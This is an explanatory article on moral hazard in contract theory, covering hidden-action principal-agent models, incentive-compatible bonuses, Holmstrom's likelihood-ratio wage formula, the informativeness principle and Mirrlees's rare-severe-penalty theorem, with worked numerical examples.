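# Moral hazard with hidden actions, and how a principal can learn an agent's response to incentives

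## The problem of paying for work that cannot be observed

Moral hazard is the incentive problem that arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work but sees only the result, not how hard or how carefully the agent worked. Results depend partly on luck, so the principal cannot reliably judge the agent's effort from them. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) gives several examples. The yield of a field depends on how carefully a tenant tends and harvests the crop, and the chance of a car crash depends on how safely the driver drives. The manager of a large company may spend its money on perks instead of on engineers for the research laboratory.

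The problem arises only when the principal and agent want different things and the result depends partly on chance. If they wanted the same thing, the agent would do what the principal wanted without being prompted. If effort alone determined the result, the principal could infer the effort from the result and pay accordingly, without watching the work.

Contract theory studies how a principal should set pay under these conditions. Its classic subjects are employees, tenants, managers and insurance customers, and computer scientists have since applied it to online freelancers and AI agents. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that writes marketing content for a brand. Providers usually charge by the token (a small unit of text) or by subscription, but the brand could instead pay according to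 profit or audience engagement.

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term "moral hazard" to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation and refused to cover people they regarded as "moral hazards". Arrow brought the idea into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. Insurance can change the risks it covers, because the chance of a house fire depends partly on carelessness, and a medical bill depends partly on the patient's choice of doctor and willingness to use medical services. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that morals had little to do with it, since people who pay nothing for care will naturally use more of it. Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser (1971) then posed the insurer's problem as a maximisation in which each customer chooses a level of self-protection, and Stephen Ross (1973) stated the problem for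 one principal and one agent. The modern treatment dates from James Mirrlees's work of the mid-1970s and Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979).

### The model

The agent chooses an action *a*, which economists often call effort, from a set of possible actions. The action costs the agent c(a). It determines only the probability p(x | a) of each outcome *x*. Outcome *x* is worth v(x) to the principal. A contract is a rule *t*, fixed in advance, that sets a payment t(x) for each outcome. The payment cannot depend on the action, because neither the principal nor a court can verify what the agent did.

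The principal first offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts then chooses an action, chance produces the outcome, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. In the standard model, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so there is no bargaining, and a court enforces whatever the parties sign.

The agent's payoff is the expected value of u(t(x)) minus c(a), where *u* describes how much the agent values money. A risk-neutral agent has u(t) = t and cares only about average pay. For a risk-averse agent, *u* flattens as pay rises, so the agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. The agent's best response to a contract is the action with the highest expected payoff. An agent who refuses the contract gets a fixed payoff ū elsewhere.

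A risk-neutral principal then chooses the payments *t*, and an action *a* to aim at, so as to

maximise Σₓ p(x | a) · [v(x) − t(x)]

subject to two constraints:

- **Participation:** Σₓ p(x | a) · u(t(x)) − c(a) ≥ ū
- **Incentive:** Σₓ p(x | a) · u(t(x)) − c(a) ≥ Σₓ p(x | a′) · u(t(x)) − c(a′), for every other action a′

The participation constraint makes accepting the contract at least as good for the agent as refusing it. The incentive constraint makes the intended action a best response to the contract. Because the principal cannot assume that the agent will follow an instruction to work hard, the payments alone must make hard work the agent's preferred choice. Economists usually assume that an agent who is indifferent between two actions picks the one the principal prefers, since a tiny change in pay would break the tie that way.

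Holmstrom built on a formulation by Mirrlees to set out the problem in this form, allowing the principal to be risk averse too. Earlier writers had treated the outcome as a function of the action and a random state of the world. Mirrlees instead let the action directly change the probability distribution of outcomes, without an explicit state, which makes the mathematics easier and the results easier to interpret.

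### Hidden action and hidden type

Moral hazard concerns actions that an agent can hide. Economists use the term adverse selection when the agent's type is hidden, meaning its private characteristics, such as its costs and abilities. Health insurance has both problems. A customer may know of an illness when buying the policy, which is a hidden type, or may see the doctor more often or take less care once insured, which is moral hazard.

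When the agent's type is hidden, the principal can offer a menu of contracts designed so that each type picks the one meant for it. When the agent's action is hidden, the principal instead makes pay vary with the outcome. Laffont and Martimort point to a deeper difference between the two problems. Uncertainty about a hidden type exists before any contract does, whereas with a hidden action the contract changes the probabilities of the outcomes by changing what the agent does.

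Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, follow Bernard Salanié in also classifying problems by who moves first. In both moral hazard and adverse selection, the uninformed party moves first, by announcing a contract or the rules of an auction. If the informed party moves first, as when a lawyer who knows whether a client is guilty decides how to present the case, the problem is one of persuasion.

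In the basic model, the principal cannot see the agent's action but knows the agent's type, meaning what each action costs the agent and what it tends to produce. A principal who lacks that knowledge faces a hidden type as well as a hidden action.

### The first best, and selling the project

The first best is the result the parties could reach if the action were observable. The incentive constraint would then no longer apply. The principal could use what Holmstrom calls a forcing contract, which specifies the action and penalises any other, and would need to pay only enough for the agent to accept. If the agent is risk averse and the principal risk neutral, the payment is the same whatever the outcome, because the principal is indifferent to bearing the risk. If both are risk neutral, the first-best action is the one that maximises expected value minus cost.

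If the agent is risk-neutral and has enough money, the principal can get the same result without observing the action by selling the agent the project. The agent pays a fixed price P up front and keeps everything the project yields, so t(x) = v(x) − P in the notation above. Because the agent now bears the full consequences of its choice, its best response is the action that maximises expected value minus cost. If the agent would get nothing by refusing, the principal can set P equal to that maximum and collect the entire surplus.

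Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent's work. Any contract, even one that depends on the action and on the random state, gives the principal some expected share *k*. If the principal instead gives the agent the whole payoff minus *k*, the principal gets *k* for certain. The agent can keep the old action and have the same expected payoff, or switch to a better action, so neither side is worse off.

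It follows from that result that moral hazard causes losses only if the agent cannot pay or dislikes risk. Economists model an agent who cannot pay by limited liability, a floor on payments that is usually zero. Dütting and colleagues observe that the principal is typically richer, so a sale puts all the risk on the party less able to bear it. A risk-averse agent's pay has to vary with the outcome to motivate work, and the agent wants compensation for that variation. Holmstrom derived a formula for how far pay should depart from ideal risk sharing at each outcome. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives conditions under which contracts on outcomes alone come arbitrarily close to the first best.

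### A worked example

A project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work, which costs it 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, or shirk, which costs nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. The principal and the agent are both risk neutral. The agent gets zero if it refuses the job, has no money, and cannot be fined.

Working yields a total surplus of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and shirking yields 40, so the first best is for the agent to work. A principal who could observe the work would pay the agent 10 for it and keep 70. Selling the agent the project for 70 would earn the principal just as much, but this agent does not have 70.

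Suppose the principal pays *b* after a success and *f* after a failure. The agent works if 0.8*b* + 0.2*f* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b* + 0.6*f*, which simplifies to *b* ≥ *f* + 25. If the principal raises *f*, she must raise *b* by the same amount and gains nothing, so she sets *f* to zero and pays a bonus of 25 for success.

| Contract | Agent's payoff from working | Agent's payoff from shirking | Agent's choice | Principal keeps |
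|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | −10 | 0 | Shirk | 40 |
| Flat wage of 10 | 0 | 10 | Shirk | 30 |
| Bonus of 12.50 | 0 | 5 | Shirk | 35 |
| Bonus of 25 | 10 | 10 | Work | 60 |
| Bonus of 40 | 22 | 16 | Work | 48 |

A bonus of 12.50 covers the cost of working on average, so it satisfies the participation constraint for an agent who works. It fails to motivate work because a shirker also succeeds 40% of the time and collects the bonus without bearing that cost. With a bonus of 25, the principal keeps 60 and the agent ends up with 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10 more than it needed to accept the job. Economists call this excess a rent. It equals what the agent would earn on average by shirking, 0.4 × 25.

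Laffont and Martimort show that if work costs *c* and raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the smallest bonus that induces it is c / (p₁ − p₀), and the rent is p₀ times that bonus. The rent therefore grows quickly as success becomes a poorer sign of work. If shirking succeeded 60% of the time, the bonus would have to be 50 and the rent would be 30. The principal would keep 40 by inducing work and 60 by paying nothing. It would therefore pay nothing, even though work would produce more in total (70 against 60, after subtracting the cost of work).

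Each unit of money that the agent can put at risk reduces its rent by one unit. If the agent has 4, it can pay 4 after a failure and receive 21 after a success, and its rent falls to 6. If it has 10, it can pay 10 after a failure and receive 15 after a success, which reduces its rent to zero and leaves the principal with 70. The first best is therefore possible even if the agent cannot afford to buy the whole project for 70.

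When success is worth 100, the rent only moves money from the principal to the agent, since the agent works and the total is still 70. Moral hazard can reduce the total when success is worth less. Let *v* be the value of success. Working is efficient when 0.8*v* − 10 ≥ 0.4*v*, that is, when *v* is at least 25. But the principal has to pay the bonus, so it gains from inducing work only when 0.8(*v* − 25) ≥ 0.4*v*, that is, when *v* is at least 50. Between 25 and 50, the principal lets the agent shirk even though working would produce a larger total. At *v* = 40, for instance, working would produce 22 in total and shirking produces 16, but the principal would keep only 12 after paying the bonus, so it lets the agent shirk and keeps the 16.

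With more actions and outcomes, the best contract is harder to see by eye. In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave a procedure for finding it. For each action, find the cheapest contract that makes it a best response, then choose the action that leaves the principal with the most. When both parties are risk neutral, finding each contract is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Dütting and colleagues work through a case with actions that cost 0, 1 and 2 and outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. The free action always produces the worthless outcome. The action that costs 1 produces the middle and best outcomes equally often, and the action that costs 2 produces the best outcome five times in six and the middle one otherwise. If the principal pays 1 for the middle outcome and 3 for the best, the agent takes the action that costs 1 and the principal keeps 2 on average. Removing the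 payment for the middle outcome, which mostly rewarded the action that costs 1, makes the agent willing to take the action that costs 2, and the principal then keeps 3.5 on average.

### What the principal knows

The bonus of 25 was based on a cost of 10 and success rates of 80% and 40%. A principal who gets these numbers slightly wrong can earn much less. If work actually cost the agent 12, the necessary bonus would be 30. If the principal offered only 25, the agent would shirk and the principal would keep 30 instead of 56. Dütting and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts, which depend on perfect knowledge of costs and probabilities and are sensitive to small changes in either.

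This leaves two questions that call for different methods. The first is what contract to offer when the principal knows the agent's costs and outcome probabilities. This is the maximisation problem above, and classical theory studies how to solve it. The second is how to find a good contract without that knowledge, by trying contracts and observing the outcomes.

Such a principal needs to learn the agent's response function, which maps each contract to the distribution of outcomes that the agent's best response produces. The principal does not have to learn the agent's costs or see the actions, because the response function contains everything about the agent that affects the principal's profit. In the example, with no pay for failure, the success rate is 40% for any bonus below 25 and 80% for any bonus of 25 or more. The principal's expected profit therefore jumps from about 30 just below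 a bonus of 25 to 60 at 25, then falls by 0.80 for each further unit of bonus, so offering one unit too little reduces profit far more than offering one unit too much.

Finding the bonus at which the agent starts to work takes repeated trials, because a single success at a bonus of 20 may come from an agent who worked or from one who shirked and got lucky. These trials cost money, and researchers measure the total loss as regret, the shortfall over many rounds against the best fixed contract. Even good data may leave the agent's response to most bonuses unknown. A principal who has tried bonuses of 10 and 40 many times, and seen success rates of 40% and 80%, knows that the agent starts to work at some bonus between them, but not which one. Whether it is 12 or 39 changes the profit per round by more than 20.

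## How the best contract uses outcomes as evidence of effort

Making a risk-averse agent's pay vary with the outcome costs the principal money, so she wants any variation to encourage as much effort as possible. Under Holmstrom's formula, pay differs from a common level according to how strongly each outcome indicates effort.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the principal is risk neutral and the agent chooses effort *a* on a continuous scale. The payment after outcome *x* is w(x) (written t(x) above), and the probability of *x* given effort *a* is f(x | a). The derivative f_a(x | a) measures how fast that probability changes as effort rises. It is positive for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.

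The principal wants the cheapest contract that gets a given effort. Holmstrom replaces the incentive constraint with the condition that a small change of effort does not help the agent, a step that can fail if a large change would help. The participation constraint stays as it was, and the incentive constraint becomes

Σₓ f_a(x | a) · u(w(x)) = c′(a)

The incentive condition sets the agent's gain from slightly more effort equal to the cost of that effort.

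Now raise the pay for a single outcome *x* by a tiny amount. Per unit of money, this costs the principal f on average, because she pays it only when *x* occurs. It adds u′ · f to the agent's expected utility, which helps with participation, and u′ · f_a to the agent's gain from extra effort, which helps with incentives. Let λ be the amount of money the principal saves when the participation constraint loosens by one unit, and μ the amount she saves when the incentive constraint does. In the best contract, cost and benefit balance at every outcome, so f = λ · u′ · f + μ · u′ · f_a. Dividing by u′ · f gives

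1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x | a) / f(x | a)

The left side is the cost, in money, of giving the agent one more unit of utility after outcome *x*. For a risk-averse agent this cost rises with pay, so a larger right side means a higher wage. The multiplier λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets how far pay departs from that level in response to evidence of effort. If μ were zero, the agent would earn the same whatever happened and have no reason to work. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive whenever the agent dislikes effort and effort shifts outcomes upwards.

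The ratio f_a/f is the continuous-effort version of the likelihood ratio. Statisticians use the same quantity to estimate an unknown parameter from data. The formula does not include v(x), the value of the outcome to the principal, so a very valuable outcome can earn the agent nothing extra if it is just as likely when the agent makes less effort.

If the agent has only two actions, working (H) and shirking (L), the formula becomes 1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]. In his Nobel lecture on this research, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls the result surprising. The principal designed the contract to make the agent work, so she already knows that the agent worked and learns nothing new about effort from a bad outcome. She still has to pay less after a bad outcome, because an agent who expected the same pay regardless would shirk.

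### A risk-averse agent, and the price of its risk

The earlier project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works and 40% if it shirks. The agent's utility from a wage *w* is now √w, working lowers its utility by 2, and it can get a utility of 4 elsewhere.

The agent works if 0.8√w_S + 0.2√w_F − 2 is at least 0.4√w_S + 0.6√w_F, where w_S and w_F are the wages after success and failure. The two square roots must therefore differ by at least 5. The agent accepts if 0.8√w_S + 0.2√w_F is at least 6. The cheapest contract meets both conditions exactly, with √w_S = 7 and √w_F = 2, so the wages are 49 and 4. Since u′ = 1/(2√w), the left side of the formula is 2√w, and the formula holds with λ = 12 and μ = 4:

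| Outcome | Chance if working | Chance if shirking | 1 − f_L/f_H | λ + μ · [1 − f_L/f_H] | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 14 | 49 |
| Failure | 20% | 60% | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Failure is four times as strong a sign of shirking as success is of work. The agent's utility from pay, √w, falls from 6 to 2 after a failure and rises from 6 to 7 after a success, so the penalty is also four times the reward.

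Expected pay is 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 4 = 40. If the principal could observe the work, she would pay a flat wage of 36, which gives the agent the same utility of 6. The extra 4 compensates the agent for bearing risk. It equals the variance of √w, because the average of w is the square of the average of √w plus that variance, or 36 + 4 = 40.

Unlike the penniless agent of the earlier example, this agent earns no rent. The extra 4 only compensates him for risk, so it is a loss to the two parties together. This loss can also lead the principal to give up on worthwhile work. An agent who shirks needs only a flat wage of 16. If the principal could observe the work, she would want it whenever success was worth at least 50. When she can't, success must be worth at least 60. Above 60, the wages stay at 49 and 4 however much success is worth.

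The price of risk falls when the outcome is better evidence of effort. If an agent who shirked succeeded only 20% of the time, the price would fall to about 1.8. If he succeeded 50% of the time, it would rise to about 7.1, because the principal needs a wider gap in pay to motivate effort when the outcome is a weaker sign of it.

When the agent can adjust effort, the principal usually accepts less effort to reduce the agent's risk. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines a machine's average running time before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the repairman's effort, the repairman would receive a flat 1/4 and supply an effort of 1. If the owner can't observe it, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² after a running time of *x*, and effort falls to 1/2.

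The trade-off is easiest to see when pay is a fixed sum plus a share α of output, output is effort plus normally distributed noise, and the agent has exponential utility. Holmström gives the best share as α = 1/(1 + r·σ²·c″), where *r* is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. More noise should therefore mean weaker incentives, but Canice Prendergast observed in 2002 that riskier settings often have stronger ones. He explained that the risk in these settings is about which work is productive, not how well the principal can measure it, so the principal gains from having the agent respond to conditions.

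### When a better outcome earns less

Pay rises with the outcome only if better outcomes are always stronger evidence of effort. This condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, means that f_a/f (or f_H/f_L with two actions) increases with *x*. Many standard distributions have this property, and economists often assume it.

It can fail even if effort always helps. Suppose the project's revenue also depends on the state of the market, which is equally likely to be good or bad and which the principal cannot see. In a bad market, failure brings in 0 and success 100. In a good market, failure brings in 200 and success 300. The agent's success rates are still 80% and 40% in both markets.

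| Value of outcome | Chance if working | Chance if shirking | Best wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 4 |
| 100 | 40% | 20% | 49 |
| 200 | 10% | 30% | 4 |
| 300 | 40% | 20% | 49 |

An outcome of 200 shows that the market was good and that the agent probably shirked, so the contract pays the agent only 4, compared with 49 for an outcome of 100. An agent who produced 200 would therefore be tempted to destroy half of it. Holmström finds it empirically implausible that pay would fall as output rises, and notes that economists can rule this out by assuming that the agent can destroy output. Dütting and colleagues list this drop in pay among the reasons to study simpler contracts.

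### Which signals belong in the contract

The principal often sees a signal *y* besides the outcome *x*, such as a supervisor's report. The formula still holds with f(x, y | a) in place of f(x | a), so pay should depend on *y* exactly when the likelihood ratio does. This means a signal should enter the contract if and only if it adds information about the action beyond what the outcome gives. This result is called the informativeness principle, and Steven Shavell also reached it in 1979. If f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a), then *y* is useless because effort affects it only through *x*.

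Basing pay on a useless signal only adds risk. In the example, the principal could toss a coin after each success and pay 64 or 36 instead of 49. The agent's expected utility would still be 7, but the average payment would rise to 50.

For the other half of the principle, Holmstrom showed that even a very noisy signal is worth using if the principal uses it lightly enough. She can pay slightly more when *y* suggests work and slightly less when it suggests shirking. The gain in incentives is proportional to the size of this adjustment, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the cost when the adjustment is small enough.

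For example, suppose a supervisor glances at the agent, who looks busy 60% of the time when working and 50% of the time when shirking. The best contract then pays 50.1 for a success if the agent looked busy and 44.8 if not. For a failure, it pays 10.4 if the agent looked busy and 0.9 if not. Expected pay falls from 40 to about 39.7. Holmstrom points out that a principal can also investigate only after bad outcomes. Here, that would mean checking one project in five and would keep about nine-tenths of the saving.

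The contract should also use information about luck, because it changes what the owner can infer about effort from the outcome. If the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control, the owner should find out which part broke and, for the same running time, pay the repairman more when it was that part. By contrast, if care affects the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover everything above it, because the size of the loss gives no further evidence of care.

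### Paying by comparison with colleagues

A colleague's result can also be informative about luck. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) traces to a 1982 paper by Holmström the result that a peer's output is valuable insofar as it filters out shocks common to both. Suppose two agents have projects like the one above, both work, and shared luck gives their results a correlation of 0.25. The best wages for each are then:

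| Own result | Colleague succeeds | Colleague fails |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| Failure | 1.7 | 18.0 |

An agent who fails earns almost nothing if the colleague succeeds, but keeps 18 if the colleague also fails, because bad luck is then a likelier explanation. Expected pay falls to about 39.5 each. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, find the same order of wages whenever results are positively correlated and agents are risk averse. A colleague's success should instead raise the agent's pay when results are negatively correlated, or when one agent's effort helps the other succeed, as with retailers of complementary products. In the second case, the colleague's success is partly evidence of the agent's own work. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, show that relative pay may even approach the first best when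 many contestants face the same conditions.

These results assume that the agents do not react to the comparison in other ways. Fleckinger and colleagues note that two agents can undo the effect of the comparison by agreeing to share the bonus, whoever wins it. Holmström notes that comparing people who work together harms cooperation. Removing the effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would also distort investment, even though the executive does not control the price. When bonuses depend on team results, each worker must guess whether the others will work. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022) show in *Monitoring Team Members* that a firm typically responds by paying some workers only for their individual results, and so ignores informative signals.

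### Limits of the principle, and what the principal has to know

The informativeness principle establishes that a signal has some value, but not how much. The supervisor's glance saves about 0.3 per project, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, points out that the principle compares a set of signals only with a larger set that contains it. It therefore cannot rank a measure that is always 70% accurate against one that is uninformative half the time and 80% accurate otherwise. Neither measure is better for every agent. The principal pays less with the second if the agent has √w utility, but the first can motivate more demanding work if pay must lie between zero and a fixed cap.

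The principle also depends on how the agent values money and on which contracts are available. Frøystein Gjesdal showed in 1982 that random pay can help both parties if effort changes the agent's attitude to risk. Holmstrom notes that if the principal can use only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may not improve any of them.

The most demanding requirement is that, to compute the payments of 49 and 4, the principal must know the agent's utility function as well as the costs and probabilities that the risk-neutral example required. Small errors matter here too. If work cost 2.2 instead of 2, the agent would accept the same contract and shirk.

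With more outcomes, the principal needs to know the whole distribution, because the likelihood ratio determines the wage for each outcome. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) shows that with logarithmic utility and normally distributed output, pay is zero up to some level of output and then rises in a straight line, provided the first-order condition is valid. Without the floor at zero, the wage formula would have no solution at very low outputs, because the likelihood ratio of a normal distribution has no lower bound. If the agent's utility is exponential instead, pay above the floor follows a curve.

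## Mirrlees's result on rare and severe penalties

A risk-averse agent wants less extra pay for bearing risk when outcomes are better evidence of effort. Mirrlees found a case in which this extra pay shrinks almost to nothing. The principal pays a flat wage unless the outcome is extremely bad, and then imposes a severe penalty. By making the penalty rarer and harsher, she can bring her profit as close as she likes to the first best.

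Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, trace the example to work Mirrlees did in 1974. *Divide and Confer* (2025) dates the paper containing the theorem to 1975 and calls the penalty result by its common nickname, the "unpleasant theorem". Economists cited the manuscript for more than two decades before the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 1999, three years after Mirrlees won the Nobel prize. The paper also showed that the first-order approach can fail.

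### The normal distribution, in numbers

Suppose output has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 1 if the agent works and 0 if he shirks, and working costs him 1 unit of utility. He receives a flat wage unless output falls below a cutoff *k*, in which case he loses D units of utility. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An agent who works then incurs the penalty with probability Φ(k − 1), and one who shirks with probability Φ(k). The agent works if

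D · [Φ(k) − Φ(k − 1)] ≥ 1

The smallest penalty that satisfies this condition gives a working agent an expected loss of D · Φ(k − 1), and the principal has to raise the flat wage to make up for it. This loss equals 1/(R − 1), where R = Φ(k)/Φ(k − 1) is a shirker's probability of incurring the penalty divided by a worker's.

| Cutoff | Chance if working | Chance if shirking | R | Penalty needed | Expected burden on a worker |
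|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 17 | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 741 | 43 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 291 | 3.5 million | 0.003 |

The penalty grows enormously, but the chance that a working agent incurs it falls even faster, because very low output is very strong evidence of shirking when output is normally distributed. An output of exactly *x* is e^(0.5 − x) times as likely from a shirker as from a worker. This ratio is about 12 at −2 and 245 at −5, and it has no upper limit. Hart and Holmstrom compare the result to a forcing contract, since the principal can treat an extremely low output almost as proof that the agent shirked.

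Suppose that the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay, and that a flat wage of 100 would be enough if the principal could observe the work. Expected pay is then about 106.4 with the cutoff at −2, 102.4 at −3 and 100.3 at −5. The penalty never takes more than the agent's wage, but a loss of 47 units of utility already leaves him with less than a billionth of a billionth of one unit of money. A penalty of 47 and one of 3.5 million are therefore practically the same in money. The contract works only if the agent cares intensely about differences between amounts of pay that are all close to zero.

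Nobody shirks under these contracts, so only agents who worked ever incur the penalty. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) notes that under any contract that exposes a risk-averse agent to risk, both parties would gain, once the work is done, by replacing the risky pay with a sure sum. The incentive therefore works only if the agent believes that the principal will not renegotiate, which here means believing that she would ruin an agent she knows has worked.

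### Agents who can cut corners

In the example, the agent either works or shirks. If he can also do half the work, the penalty has to be larger. Suppose half the work costs him 0.5 and gives a mean output of 0.5. With the cutoff at −3 and a penalty of 759, an agent who does half the work incurs the penalty once in 4,300 times. His total expected cost is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, compared with 1.02 if he works fully, so he chooses half the work. The principal needs a penalty of about 2,490 to prevent this, which raises the expected burden on a fully working agent from 0.024 to 0.079.

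The theorem still holds when the agent can vary effort continuously. Stole sketches a proof, which compares how much incentive the penalty provides with how much it costs a working agent:

1. Choose a very low cutoff, and let M be the value of the likelihood ratio f_a/f there. M is a large negative number.
2. Below the cutoff the ratio is lower still. Each unit of expected penalty therefore gives the agent at least |M| units of incentive to raise effort slightly.
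3. The incentive needed is c′(a\*), the marginal cost of effort at the first-best level a\*. The expected penalty is therefore at most c′(a\*)/|M|.
4. As the cutoff falls, |M| grows without limit and the expected penalty goes to zero.

For the normal distribution, |M| is (a\* − k)/σ², which grows only in proportion to the distance between the cutoff and the mean. The contract therefore approaches the first best much more slowly than in the example with two actions. If effort costs a²/2 and the principal wants an effort of 1, the expected burden is about 0.30 with the cutoff at −2 and still 0.16 at −5. To reduce it to 0.01, she would have to set the cutoff about 100 standard deviations below the mean and the penalty at a number with more than 2,000 digits.

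### Conditions on utility and on outcomes

The argument requires that the agent's utility can fall without limit and that very bad outcomes can be arbitrarily strong evidence of shirking. Stole states the theorem for normally distributed output and unlimited punishments. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009) observe in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* that a lower bound on utility rules out the example.

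If the agent in the two-action example can lose at most 10 units, the principal cannot move the cutoff below about −1.2, because a rarer penalty of 10 would no longer make work worthwhile. The expected burden therefore cannot fall below about 0.14. Penalties are also limited for an agent whose utility is √w, as in the earlier project example, because his utility from pay cannot fall below zero.

The abstract of Mirrlees's published paper seems to contradict this, because it describes a model with "bounded agent's utility". The most likely explanation is that utility is bounded only from above. The utility function −1/w, for instance, never rises above zero but falls without limit as pay approaches zero. If utility were also bounded from below, the result could not hold with normal output, because the size of the penalty would be limited and its effect on incentives would vanish as it became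 rarer.

A bounded penalty can be enough when some outcomes are impossible for an agent who works. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 5*, give an example in which output equals effort plus noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. An agent who supplies an effort of 1 never produces less than 0, while an agent who supplies no effort produces less than 0 half the time. If the effort costs 1, a penalty of 2 units for any output below 0 is enough to motivate the agent to work. An agent who works never pays the penalty, so the principal gets exactly the first best.

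With other kinds of noise, an outcome in the tail can be much weaker evidence than it is under the normal distribution. The next table gives the expected burden on a working agent in the two-action example for three kinds of noise, all with standard deviation 1. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink at a constant exponential rate. Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom is a common model for data with frequent extreme values.

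| Noise | Cutoff −2 | Cutoff −3 | Cutoff −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Laplace | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Student's *t* | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.42 |

Under Laplace noise, a shirker is about four times as likely as a worker to produce output below any negative cutoff, so lowering the cutoff doesn't help the principal. Under Student's *t* noise, lowering it hurts the principal, because extremely low output is mostly due to bad luck. The result therefore depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, as well as on how much the agent fears the penalty.

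### Why no contract is the best one

When the theorem applies, the principal's maximisation problem has no solution. She can improve any contract of this kind by lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, but no contract reaches the first best. In the limit, the penalty would disappear, leaving a flat wage under which the agent would shirk.

The wage formula has no solution here either, because its right side becomes negative at very low outputs.

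Economists have ensured that the problem has a solution by adding assumptions. According to Kadan and colleagues, Holmstrom limited how high or low pay could go and how much it could vary across outcomes, which might exclude better contracts. Grossman and Hart assumed a finite number of outcomes, each with a probability that stays above some positive minimum whatever the agent does. Kadan and colleagues assume that the agent's utility and the principal's losses both have lower bounds, and they allow random payments.

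The problem can also have causes other than extreme evidence. In *Existence and non existence in the moral hazard problem*, Swinkels and Moroni construct examples in which unbounded likelihood ratios are not central. If utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as logarithmic utility does at zero, then no best contract exists for some costs of effort.

### Limits on punishment, and errors about the tail

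Real penalties have limits. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, observe that a new chief executive may hope to earn hundreds of millions if the firm does well but could rarely pay such sums if it does badly. Minimum wages and social norms also limit how low pay can go. Georgiadis adds that the threat of a huge fine is not credible if the agent cannot pay it. Limits on punishment also matter when no money is involved. *Divide and Confer* studies how a decision-maker can draw on other people's information without paying them or verifying what they report. Because the punishment she can impose is limited, she cannot concentrate it all on one vanishingly rare event. She has to spread it over a range of events, and the outcome stays a definite distance from the first best.

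Hart and Holmstrom think it would be misleading to repair the example just by bounding utility or the likelihood ratio, because its more fundamental flaw is that the principal must know the agent's utility and the distribution of output exactly. A small error is enough to break the contract with the cutoff at −5. If the standard deviation is really 0.9 instead of 1, a shirker's expected penalty is about 0.05, far less than the cost of working, so he shirks. If it is really 1.1, the expected burden on a worker is 0.086 instead of 0.003, and an agent who knows this turns the job down.

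The agent also has to judge the tail correctly. His decision to work depends on the difference between a one in 3.5 million chance of the penalty if he shirks and a one in a billion chance if he works. An agent who treats both as zero will shirk. An agent who thinks the chance is one in a million even if he works expects to lose 3.5 units, more than three times the cost of the work, and will refuse the contract.

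Hart and Holmstrom also point out that an agent who sees his results as they come in will adjust his effort to them. Suppose that a week's output is the sum of two halves with equal and independent noise, that working costs the agent 0.5 in each half, and that the principal uses the cutoff of −3 with the penalty of 2,490. If the first half yields its expected 0.5, the expected penalty for shirking the rest of the week is only 0.001, so the agent stops working. He works in the second half only if output in the first was below about −0.5, which happens 8% of the time if he worked in the first half. A contract that pays a constant share of output avoids this, because the reward for further effort is the same whatever has happened so far.

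### Too few penalties to learn from

A principal would have almost no data for checking her assumptions about the tail. In a thousand projects by working agents, she should expect one or two outputs below −2, and she has about one chance in a million of seeing any below −5. Those projects would let her estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, but she could use that estimate to set the penalty only by assuming that the normal curve still holds six standard deviations from the mean. To confirm directly, with 95% confidence, that a penalty of 3.5 million costs a working agent no more than 0.01 on average, she would need about a billion projects by working agents with no output below −5.

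She can more easily find out whether agents respond to the contract, because a hundred projects are plenty to distinguish an average output of 1 from an average of 0. But if agents accept and work, she still does not know whether they judged the tail correctly or made a guess that happened to suit her. Another agent with a different guess may shirk or refuse the contract.

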